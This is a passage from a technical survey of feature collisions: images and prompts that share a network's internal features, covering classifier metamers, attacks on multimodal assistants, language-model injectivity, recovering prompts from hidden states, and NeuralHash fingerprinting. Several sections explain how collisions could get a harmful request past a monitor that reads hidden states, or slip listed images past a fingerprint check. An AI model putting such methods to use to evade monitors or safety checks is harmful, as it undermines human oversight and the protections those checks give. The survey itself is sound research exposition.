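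They repeated the test on VGG-16, a photograph classifier from 2014, at the first fully connected layer after its convolutions. The network again assigned all 2,000 mixtures from each region to A's class, with average confidences from 0.963 to 0.996. The polytope proposition doesn't guarantee this result. In VGG-16, the polytope lies in the space of features that enter the layer, and averaging two images doesn't average their features, because the images first pass through thirteen convolutional layers with ReLUs. The experiment therefore shows that the mixtures keep the class in practice, but not that the colliding images themselves form a polytope.

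The corners of a region look almost identical to each other. They were 12% to 13% as far apart as ordinary pairs of images on MNIST, and 12% to 24% on VGG-16. Li and colleagues call these regions large, and explain that people overlook the differences because they consist of fine, rapidly varying detail.

A colliding image can nevertheless look completely unlike A. The search for every corner starts from the same picture B and changes it only slightly, so all the corners still look like B. The distance between corners measures the width of the region near B, not how far B is from A. In a footnote, Li and colleagues concede that it might be harmless for a network to confuse the corners with each other, but not to confuse them with A. In the second MNIST test, for example, the network confidently classified pictures that were clearly not 7s as 7s.

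To get corners that people can tell apart, they restricted the search to images assembled from pieces of real photographs. They cut about 37 million patches of 32 × 32 pixels out of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each position in a starting image, they retrieved the most similar patches and let the search adjust only how these were blended. Starting from a photograph of a church, they looked for images that collided with the church and for others that collided with a cleaver. The corners now differed in visible details, and the network still assigned every sampled mixture of them to the class of the image they were meant to collide with.

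| Search | Confidence on A | Average confidence on mixtures | Distance between corners, relative to ordinary pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, from A (a 7) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13% |
| MNIST, from another digit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13% |
| VGG-16, from another photograph | 0.993 | 0.995 | 13% |
| VGG-16 with patches, church to church | 0.952 | 0.877 | 23% |
| VGG-16 with patches, church to cleaver | 0.999 | 0.800 | 26% |

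The mixtures differed visibly, but confidence in "cleaver" fell from 0.999 to an average of 0.800, so the mixtures cannot have had quite the same features as the cleaver. A looser match may be enough to fool a classifier but not a system that compares features directly.

### Swapping the part of an image that a classifier ignores

Jacobsen and colleagues constructed exact collisions without a search, using a network that can also run backwards. Their fully invertible RevNet outputs as many numbers as it receives, and each full set of outputs comes from exactly one input. The classifier uses only some of these numbers, one score per class. They call the scores z_s and the unused outputs z_n.

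They run the network F on both pictures, take the scores from A and the unused numbers from B, and run the combined list backwards:

x = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B).

The resulting image has the same scores as A, up to rounding. They call it a logit metamer. Logits are scores before they are converted into probabilities, and a metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response.

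A toy version outputs the sum and the difference of two pixels, and the classifier uses only the sum. A = (3, 5) gives a sum of 8 and a difference of −2, while B = (10, 2) gives 12 and 8. Combining A's sum with B's difference gives a sum of 8 and a difference of 8, which only the pixels (8, 0) produce.

The 2018 experiments covered handwritten digits and ImageNet. In both, the metamers looked like B, sometimes with coloured blotches. On ImageNet, the network gave them the same scores as A for all 1,000 classes. This network was a reasonably good classifier for its time, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

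The metamers look like B because the unused numbers, z_n, contain most of the picture, including its subject. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise digits from z_n alone. It misclassified 0.34% of test images, compared with 0.39% for the original scores. Training had put the digit's identity into the scores without removing it from z_n.

High accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't rule out this kind of insensitivity. In another experiment, the inputs were points on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the task was to identify the sphere. A classifier that ignores the last coordinate when measuring a point's distance from the centre can reach perfect accuracy, because one coordinate in 100 hardly affects the distance of a random point. But an attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only that coordinate,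 without changing the classifier's answer.

These collisions appear only in the scores used for classification. The invertible network gives different images different features at every earlier layer, and a system that compared all of the network's outputs would distinguish A from the metamer.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards. They adjusted the pixels of various images for 3,000 gradient steps to minimise the average squared difference between each image's 1,000 scores and those of A. The method is similar to that of Sabour and colleagues, but it matches the final scores and doesn't limit how much the pixels can change. The resulting images had approximately the same scores as A, so the same kind of failure can also occur in networks that aren't invertible.

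### Moving along the first layer's null space

Ozbulak and colleagues use the null directions of a network's first layer. Their null-space search adds a multiple of one such direction φ to an image:

x̂ = x + βφ.

This method requires no gradients, no repeated steps and no weights beyond the first layer. In the toy case, φ is (1, −1), and β = 5 turns (3, 5) into (8, 0). An attacker can vary the direction and multiplier across an image to change one region and leave the others intact.

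The experiments (2026) used classifiers and segmentation networks, which label every pixel with the object it belongs to. As the distortion grew, ViT-Base's five highest-ranked predictions stayed the same, and so did the outlines predicted by a segmentation network based on MobileNet-V3. ViT-Base is the cleaner test because its patches don't overlap. Ozbulak and colleagues describe some of the distorted pictures as unrecognisable, but they didn't test this with people.

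The method has no picture B, so the result usually looks like the original covered with a repeated pattern. If the null space is large, an attacker could instead combine null directions to bring the image as close as possible to another picture, though Ozbulak and colleagues don't try this. The approach would work best on a network such as DeiT-Tiny, and hardly at all on ViT-Base, whose null space is far smaller. Even on DeiT-Tiny, the dimensions outside the null space probably carry much of the visible structure, because the first layer has to preserve the information used for classification.

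Liu and colleagues extended the idea from the patch layer to the whole encoder of a vision transformer. The encoder is nonlinear, so it has no null space in the strict sense. They instead searched for changes to its input that leave its output almost the same.

Collisions can also mislead software that measures how similar two images look. LPIPS, a widely used measure, compares the features that a trained network computes for each image, and a score of 0 means the features are the same. Ozbulak and colleagues distorted 100 images by increasing amounts and found that LPIPS stayed at 0, while PSNR, an older measure based directly on pixel differences, registered the growing distortion. They conclude that relying only on learned measures such as LPIPS is risky.

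That conclusion holds only if the collision was made for the network inside LPIPS, since a null direction of one network's first layer is generally not a null direction of another's. LPIPS normally uses AlexNet, VGG-16 or SqueezeNet. By Ozbulak and colleagues' count, the first layers of VGG-16 and SqueezeNet have no null directions. AlexNet's filter matrix has some, but because its windows overlap, they may not give colliding images. Anyone who relies on LPIPS can reduce the risk by also checking pixel differences or comparing the features of a second network.

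Ozbulak and colleagues also applied their method to ordinary adversarial examples. They first altered an image with a standard attack so that ViT-Base misclassified it, then added a null direction. The resulting image had different noise but received the same wrong prediction, and a small enough β kept the total change within the attack's original pixel limit. They did the same with an attack on segmentation. They argue that adversarial examples pose a greater risk than previously thought, because each one may have countless colliding versions.

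The new images offer only a modest benefit to an attacker who already has a working adversarial example. They cause the same error as the old one, so the attacker can't use them to fool any additional network or obtain a different wrong answer. But the attacker can generate many variants with little computation, and these could help against a filter that blocks known malicious files or recognises a particular noise pattern in the pixels. They wouldn't help against a detector that examines the network's own features, because all the variants have the same features and the detector would catch either all of them or none. Repeating a standard attack from different random starting points also produces variants, but takes more computation.

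### Walking to another picture at constant confidence

A classifier's decision depends on much less than a full list of features. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, kept only one number high, the network's confidence that an image belongs to A's class. Their method, Level Set Traversal, starts at A and moves towards B in small steps. (A level set is the set of all inputs for which a function has the same value.)

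Each step has three parts:

- Compute the direction d = B − x from the current image x to B, and the gradient g of the classification error for A's class.
- Remove the part of d that lies along g, and move a fraction η of what remains: η(d − g(g·d)/‖g‖²).
- Make a small additional change that raises the confidence, to compensate for any loss.

The walk stops if the confidence falls too far below its original value. Moving at right angles to the gradient leaves the confidence unchanged to a first approximation, and an image with 150,528 values has 150,527 such directions. In the toy case, the step from (3, 5) towards (10, 2) is (7, −3). Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (5, −5), and a full step again leads to (8, 0).

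Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the method on ResNet-50 and on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. They used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as A and, for each one, five random pictures of other classes as B. They also tested versions of both networks trained to resist adversarial examples. In one walk on the standard ResNet-50, A was a goose and the final image looked like a Scottish terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

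For the standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from B by about 2 units per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale, and by about 12 at the most changed value. For the standard DeiT-S, the figures were about 3 and 30. On the straight line from A to the final image, ResNet-50's confidence averaged 0.96, compared with 0.99 on A. DeiT-S's average confidence was higher on the line (0.94) than on A (0.85), because the third part of each step can raise the confidence above its starting value.

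A picture of a terrier that a tiny change turns into a "goose" is also an ordinary adversarial example. The new finding is an unbroken path of high-confidence images between it and A. When Balasubramanian and colleagues used a standard attack on 1,000 pairs, A and the altered image both received high confidence, but images halfway between them received almost none. With their own method, confidence stayed high all the way. The region the network labels "goose" therefore has arms that extend towards pictures of many other classes. Much of the space between the arms is outside the region, and ResNet-50's average confidence over triangles between A and two final images was only 0.56.

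An attacker who wants a misclassified image needs only the end of the path. For someone trying to repair the classifier, the whole path is useful because it shows that the errors are not isolated points that a few extra training examples could remove. The method isn't evidence of feature collisions, however, because it preserves only one number, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues matched 1,000 scores and Sabour and colleagues matched a full layer of features. A search system that compares embeddings could easily distinguish the goose from the false goose.

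### What people see in images that match a network's features

The experiments so far relied mostly on the researchers' own impressions of what the images looked like. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested under controlled conditions whether people would recognise the subject of A in an image with the same features as A.

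They replaced picture B with random static and set no limit on how far the pixels could change. For each image, they took 24,000 gradient steps to minimise ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(A)‖/‖fₖ(A)‖ at a chosen stage of a network. In networks with shortcuts, they matched features only at stages where all the branches merge.

An image was kept only if its features matched those of A, by three different measures, more closely than would be expected from a million random pairs of images. The network also had to put it in the same class as A. The matches were approximate but close, typically with correlations near 1.

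The test used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Online participants saw each photograph once, either in its original form or as a metamer from one stage of a network. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and the participant then chose one of 16 icons. Excluding anyone who missed more than one of 16 easy control questions left 270 people across 12 experiments, with about 20 in each main comparison.

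In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified about 89% of ordinary photographs, and online participants did at least as well. Metamers from early stages of the networks looked much like the originals, and people could usually name them. Recognition fell at later stages and ended near 1 in 16 (about 6%), the rate expected from guessing. This happened for all ten standard image networks in the first two experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Many of the late-stage images looked like static to people, but the networks classified them as reliably as photographs.

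Feather and colleagues found a similar decline in four networks that had learned without category labels, so labels alone don't explain the decline. Metamers from the late stages of two speech-recognition networks sounded like noise, and listeners could rarely pick out the word. Adversarial training made image metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as photographs.

The experiment by Feather and colleagues shows that a network's late features can match those of a photograph almost perfectly even when people can't recognise anything in the image. It doesn't show what a typical colliding image looks like, because the search method affects how the images look. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images, people recognised more of them, although still far fewer than the photographs. They also acknowledge that starting from static doesn't give a fair sample of all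 matching images.

The differences a network ignores are mostly specific to that network. Other networks, like people, generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers made for a standard ResNet-50. If all networks ignored the same differences, the others would have recognised these metamers.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) followed this up by matching the features of several networks at once. For groups of convolutional networks, the resulting images could look natural and be recognisable even at late layers, as one would expect if the joint match removes each network's peculiarities. Groups of standard transformers produced images that were neither natural nor recognisable, and groups of transformers trained for robustness produced natural-looking images that scored poorly on recognition. Requiring a match across several transformers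 may therefore be a weak check on whether an image shows what its features suggest.

Static whose features match a photograph's is useful to an attacker only where nobody looks at the image. The images Sabour and colleagues made are more dangerous because they look like ordinary photographs of something else. The two results are compatible because a clear picture of A, a clear picture of B with faint noise, and static can all produce the same late features.

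### Image encoders in multimodal assistants

Most of these experiments used classifiers designed between 2012 and 2021. A multimodal assistant, which answers questions about pictures, has an image encoder that turns each picture into vectors for a language model. If two pictures collide at the encoder's output, the language model cannot tell them apart, however capable it is.

Some unaltered photographs nearly collide in CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a test made of "CLIP-blind pairs", photographs with similar embeddings in CLIP but very different ones in DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. The photographs in a pair differ in ways such as the direction an object faces, the number of objects or the camera's viewpoint. The test has 135 pairs, 15 for each of nine kinds of difference, and an encoder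 gets a pair right only if it assigns the correct caption to both pictures.

An OpenAI CLIP model got 17 of the 135 pairs right (12.59%), according to *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026). Random guessing between two captions would get about 25%. A score below chance would be expected from near-collisions, because if both pictures had the same embedding, CLIP would choose the same caption for both and fail every time. However, the people who built the test selected pairs that CLIP confuses, so the score doesn't indicate how often ordinary photographs nearly collide. There are also only 15 pairs for each kind of difference, so the results for individual kinds are too noisy to interpret.

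The weakness also appears in assistants. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an older open assistant that uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder, scored 24.7 on questions about CLIP-blind pairs, which is again about as good as guessing. Replacing the encoder with an improved version, while keeping the assistant's training the same, raised the score significantly, so at least part of the problem lay in the encoder.

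Evidence for newer encoders is less direct. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) examined medical images of normal and unusual anatomy in two assistants, Qwen3-VL 8B and MedMO-8B-Next. For most of the ten most common questions, the closest pair of one normal and one unusual image had more similar embeddings than a typical pair of normal images. This is a lenient test, because it compares the closest of many pairs with an average pair. The study also averaged each image's patch vectors into one before comparing them. Averaging can itself produce near-collisions, and the language model receives the separate vectors, not their average. The paper doesn't attribute the assistants' mistakes to the encoder alone.

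An assistant's answer may also fail to reflect differences that its encoder has preserved. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measures how much an assistant's predicted next words change when someone blurs the part of the picture that a question is about. It attributes small changes to a disconnect between the encoder and the language model. Two pictures that get the same answer may therefore have quite different embeddings.

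Attackers now use feature matching against these assistants too. The weights of most commercial systems are secret, so attackers match features on a public substitute encoder. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses essentially the same objective as Sabour and colleagues did a decade earlier. It changes one picture slightly until its features resemble those of another, so that the assistant describes the wrong picture. Earlier versions of this attack worked on assistants whose encoders were similar to the substitute, but often failed on those whose encoders had been trained differently. The 2026 method therefore matches features from several kinds of encoder at once.

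## Do language models give different prompts the same internal state?

Exact collisions are much rarer for text than for images, which first pass through an image encoder. In exact arithmetic, almost every choice of weights gives each prompt a different internal state. Computers round numbers, so some long prompts must collide, but published searches have found no collisions at the precision models normally use.

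### The theorem

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each token with a vector. The layers of a transformer then update these vectors. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Therefore, only the hidden state at the last position can reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses that state after the last layer to predict the next token.

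Write r(s; θ) for the final last-token state of prompt s in a model with weights θ. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length. The theorem has conditions. The model must use smooth components, such as GELU instead of ReLU. Its starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

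A statement that holds with "probability one" can still have exceptions. A random number between 0 and 1 could be exactly ½, but the probability of that is zero. Mathematicians say such exceptions have measure zero.

The theorem is about internal states, and two prompts that end in "answer with yes or no" can get the same reply from different states. Identical replies therefore don't disprove it, though according to a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of people posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly did. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a small change to the proof that extends it to the full list of next-token probabilities. Two prompts that both get a "yes" would then still differ slightly in the probability of at least one token.

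### How the proof works

Suppose a toy model has two tokens, 0 and 1, and every prompt has the form x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are tokens. The state is a single number, ax₁ + bx₂, where a and b are the weights. The prompts 00, 01, 10 and 11 give 0, b, a and a + b. Two of these numbers are equal only if a = 0, b = 0, a = b or a = −b. Each condition is a line in the plane of possible weights, and a random point misses all four lines with probability one.

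The proof for a full transformer has the same shape:

1. *The state depends smoothly on the weights.* More precisely, it is an analytic function of them, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. The exponentials in attention layers are analytic, and so is GELU. Layer normalisation qualifies because of the small constant that prevents division by zero. Combining analytic functions gives another analytic function, so the property carries over to the whole model.
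2. *Collisions are either universal or exceptional.* For two fixed prompts, let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², which is zero exactly when they collide. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. ReLU breaks this rule, because it is zero for all negative numbers but not for positive ones.
3. *Some weights separate the two prompts.* A single example is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off the layers, so that the last state is just the token's vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention layer to copy the first differing token into the last position.
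4. *Training does not undo this.* A gradient step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training error and η the step size. This can stretch and fold the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region that has volume onto a set of measure zero. If the weights had a continuous distribution before the step, they have one afterwards.

The first three steps cover one pair of prompts. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

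Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last-token states of every layer and to other smooth training methods, including the widely used Adam. He notes that the proof does not cover some practices, such as clipping the gradients or updating the weights in low precision. Developers of large models commonly do both. The theorem therefore describes an idealised version of training, though this is no reason to expect collisions.

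The theorem also does not protect against someone who sets the weights by hand. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of two tokens with the same vector, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing the model computes.

### Why layers can discard information while the model keeps it

Individual transformer layers, such as layer normalisation, do give different inputs the same output. The toy model above also has a null direction, (b, −a). With a = 1 and b = 0.6, the inputs (0, 0) and (0.6, −1) both give 0.

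But only four points in the plane are prompts, and (0.6, −1) is not one of them. No two of the four differ along the null direction. Real prompts are also isolated points, because a user can't type a token 60% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The earlier toy layer that adds two pixels corresponds to a = b = 1, which lies on one of the exceptional lines, so 01 and 10 collide in that layer.

Image files also form a finite set, because their colour values are whole numbers. In exact arithmetic, the same reasoning would rule out exact collisions between image files at the first layer of DeiT-Tiny for almost all weights, despite the layer's 112,896 null dimensions. In practice, images can be changed in much smaller steps than text. An attacker can adjust thousands of colour values slightly to follow a null direction closely and produce a near-collision. Changing a token swaps one whole vector for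 another, which usually moves the input much further and in a direction the attacker cannot fine-tune.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted a pair as a collision if its states were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found none. They later added two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits. The smallest distances between any two prompts were:

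| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 14B, 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances between states grow with depth, but the states also get longer. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states in each layer of several Llama-3 and Qwen models, the result stayed roughly constant across layers. Relative to the length of the states, the later layers therefore don't separate prompts much better than the earlier ones.

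Random prompts are rarely similar, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a harder test. They took the 10 prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They reported more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B, again with no collision. If they compared only continuations of the same prompt, that figure fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would give fewer than 13 billion pairs.

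If that reading is right, the two prompts in each pair differed only in their last token. Such pairs should be among the easiest to separate, because the last token's vector feeds directly into the last state. The test is weaker evidence about prompts that differ only in one word many pages before the end. The paper calls the test exhaustive, but the blog post about it disagrees and treats the test as a sanity check.

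The same post calls the threshold of 10⁻⁶ somewhat arbitrary. All the distances in the table are at least a thousand times larger, so a somewhat higher threshold would not have changed the count. But distances of 0.001 or 0.6 may not be large in practice. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared the states of TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, in two common 16-bit number formats. Changing the format moved the state of the same prompt by an average of 0.002 in the first layer and 0.93 in the last, across 50 maths problems.

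Those shifts are about as large as the smallest gaps between different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in scale. Still, it suggests that someone who obtained a state but didn't know exactly how the computer had rounded it might confuse the closest prompts, even though their states differ.

### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Companies often store models at low precision to save memory and time, which is called quantisation. Weight quantisation rounds the numbers that define the model. Activation quantisation rounds the features that the model computes for each prompt, which creates a much more direct risk of collisions.

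Rounding a model's weights, called quantisation, slightly changes the function it computes, but the model can still compute its states at higher precision. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the last layer was 1.27 at full precision, 6.60 with 8-bit weights and 2.28 with 4-bit weights. The full-precision figure differs from the 0.620 in the main test, perhaps because the prompts differed. They report that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance, but this is true of only four of their six comparisons. In the other two, the distance rose by about 54% and 79%. Larger distances may simply reflect larger states, so these results are not good evidence that quantisation separates prompts better.

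Von Strauss ran 100,000 film reviews and web texts through Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights at 16-bit precision, and stored the last-token states from every layer. He then rounded the stored states and counted those that were identical bit for bit. He found no collisions at 16 or 8 bits. At 4 bits, he found 1,713 colliding pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

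His rounding method was crude, as he acknowledges. For each layer, he found the largest value R in any state and divided the range from −R to R into equal steps of size

δ = 2R / (2ᵇ − 1),

where b is the number of bits. A single extreme value therefore coarsens everything else. If R is 75, the step is 10 at 4 bits, and every number between −5 and 5 becomes zero. At 8 bits, the step is about 0.6. Practical systems often use a separate scale for each feature or cut off extreme values, which should produce fewer collisions at the same number of bits.

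A short calculation gives a safe step size. Rounding moves each of a state's d numbers by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole state by at most √d · δ/2. Two states that are m apart cannot meet if each moves by less than m/2. There are therefore no collisions as long as

δ < m/√d,

where m is the smallest distance between any two prompts in the set. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, so the step must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance. Von Strauss reports that 8-bit rounding met this condition in every layer and that 4-bit rounding failed it in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. However, his estimate of m was the distance that 99% of prompts kept from their nearest neighbour, not the true minimum, so the agreement supports the explanation without proving that 8 bits are safe.

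### More prompts than states

The theorem treats each feature as a real number with infinitely many digits, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A last-token state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. Above about 65,536 / 17 ≈ 3,860 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts of a given length than states, and at least two of them must have exactly the same state. At 8 bits per number, this happens from about 1,930 tokens, and at 4 bits from about 970.

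Many current models accept prompts far longer than that, so exact last-token collisions exist in them, even though the theorem rules out such collisions for almost all weights in exact arithmetic. The proof doesn't carry over to rounded arithmetic because rounding is not an analytic function. It is constant over whole intervals, as ReLU is for negative inputs.

The count applies only to the last position. Each additional token also adds a hidden state of 65,536 bits, so prompts never outnumber the possible states of a whole layer.

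Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, used a similar count to limit what a model can write. Suppose a transformer cannot distinguish values closer than ε and keeps its vectors within a distance r of zero. With d numbers at each of m positions, it can then produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different output sequences. The exponent includes all m positions because an answer of several tokens depends on the states of the whole prompt, while the next token alone depends only on the last state. They conclude that for any given prompt length, most sufficiently long texts are ones that no prompt can make the model write.

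Random sampling has almost no chance of finding the collisions that the counting argument guarantees. If prompts were spread evenly over 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, the chance of a collision among 5 billion pairs would be about 1 in 2⁶⁵⁵⁰⁰. Real states are not spread evenly, but even if a model could reach only 2¹⁰⁰ of them, the chance would be about 4 in 10²¹. We would therefore expect to find no collisions in the sample whether or not any exist. Finding none shows that ordinary prompts very rarely collide, but it is little evidence about what a deliberate search could find.

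### Prompts built to be close

Some pairs of prompts with nearly identical states are easy to construct. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared prompts with copies that repeat the last token once more, such as strings of 100 and 101 ones. They proved that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the strings grow, provided that information about token positions fades with distance.

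This happens because attention takes weighted averages. Suppose a prompt has ten other tokens followed by a run of ones, and attention gives every token equal weight. With 100 ones, the ones get 100/110 ≈ 0.9091 of the weight. With 101, they get 101/111 ≈ 0.9099. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has steps of 1/256 in this range, so both shares round to 0.9102 and the average is the same with or without the extra token.

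In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference between the last-layer states of such strings was close to the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. With varied digits, the states also moved closer as the prompt grew, but more slowly. Barbero and colleagues link this to mistakes in counting and copying. When they asked Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. In Gemma, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct.

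Nikolaou and colleagues saw no such decline in GPT-2 Small, where the smallest distance rose over the first few tokens and then levelled off. The findings are compatible because one concerns sampled text and the other strings built to have close states. Von Strauss found an intermediate effect, in which the states of the hardest pairs moved less per differing token in longer prompts.

*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the proof by Barbero and colleagues covers only a repeated last token, and gives a more general continuity result for decoder-only transformers. It adds that early tokens are a special case, because changing the first token strongly affects the few tokens after it. An attacker looking for close states would therefore do better to hide the difference in the middle or near the end of a long, repetitive prompt. But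 two prompts that differ by one digit in a long string are of little use to an attacker, and no one has yet shown that the same method can hide a meaningful instruction.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

If no other prompt has the same states, then someone who obtains the states can in principle work out the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, SIPIT. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at *every* position of one layer. It works from left to right:

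1. The state at the first position depends only on the first token. Run candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed state, and keep that token.
2. The state at the second position depends only on the first two tokens, and the first is now known. Try candidates for the second token in the same way.
3. Continue until the last position.

A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 could be any of about 10⁹⁴ sequences. Recovering it one token at a time takes at most 20 × 50,257, or about a million, checks. SIPIT needs far fewer because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It also works on noisy states, as long as the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position.

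On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds each on average. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the method doesn't rely on guessing plausible text. Trying candidates in random order also recovered all the prompts but took over an hour for each. On 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, taking about 2 minutes per prompt on Mistral and 9 on Llama. It tried roughly 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

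In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released code on 100 other prompts for GPT-2 Small and also recovered every one, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own, slower method fully recovered 96% of the same prompts. Most of its mistakes involved very common tokens such as "the" and "and", whose vectors lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, and they suspect that randomly generated passwords would be too. An attacker can check the result without the original text by running the recovered prompt through the model and comparing the states.

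These results matter for services that store hidden states or send them between computers. For example, a phone might run the first layers of a model and send only the resulting states to a server, so the text never leaves the phone. But anyone with the model's weights and those states can recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore argue that the law should treat stored states like prompts.

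They claim more than their experiments show when they describe the last-token state as identifying the whole input. SIPIT cannot work from that state alone, and for prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens, 16-bit states cannot all be unique. A single vector can still reveal a lot about a short text. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct 32-token texts from one embedding each. The network got 81.3% of the tokens right for one embedding model, without using that model during the attack.

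A service could protect stored states by adding random noise to make different prompts hard to tell apart. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 noise settings against an attacker who picks the best match from a large set of candidate prompts. No setting gave moderate privacy while keeping the states even moderately useful. On Mistral-7B, a simple attacker succeeded 7% of the time against one carefully shaped kind of noise, compared with more than 90% of the time against other noise that damaged the model's predictions by a similar amount. But an attacker who knew the shape of the noise and allowed for it succeeded every time. Another kind of noise stopped the recovery of whole prompts from GPT-2 but made the states much less useful. Bell concludes that better protection requires a different model design.

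### When a collision would help an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants a harmful request to get past a monitor that reads a model's hidden states. If the request had exactly the same states as a harmless one at every position of some layer, the monitor would let it through. But every later layer would match too, so the model would compute the same next-token probabilities for both requests and respond to the harmful one as if it were the harmless one.

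If two prompts match only in the last token's final state, the model gives the next token the same probabilities for both. Almost everything else it has stored can still differ. The model uses what it stored for earlier layers when it writes the second token of its answer, so the answers can diverge from there. If everything the model goes on to use matched, the whole answer would have to be the same.

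An attacker therefore needs two prompts that match in whatever a system checks but differ in what the model uses. For example, a system that compared only the 4-bit copies would treat the pairs that collided at 4 bits as identical, even though the model, running at 16 bits, kept them apart. Caches and search engines that match by embedding allow many more such mismatches, because they need only an approximate match between single vectors.

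## Can collisions defeat image fingerprinting?

Collisions can defeat the fingerprint itself. Someone with the network's weights can alter most harmless photographs to match a chosen fingerprint, and can alter almost any listed photograph so that it no longer matches. Getting an innocent person reported is much harder, because a well-designed system checks a match in other ways before anyone acts on it. These checks don't catch listed photographs that have been altered to avoid a match.

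### How NeuralHash works

This kind of fingerprint is called a perceptual hash. A learned perceptual hash computes its features with a trained network. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to use one, NeuralHash, to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud Photos, its online storage service.

NeuralHash turns 128 features of an image into 96 bits. According to Struppek and colleagues, the features come from a network with 1.8 million weights that takes a 360 × 360 pixel image. Apple trained the network to give similar features to altered copies of one picture and different features to different pictures. NeuralHash then multiplies the features by a fixed matrix to get 96 numbers, and writes 1 for each positive number and 0 for each negative one.

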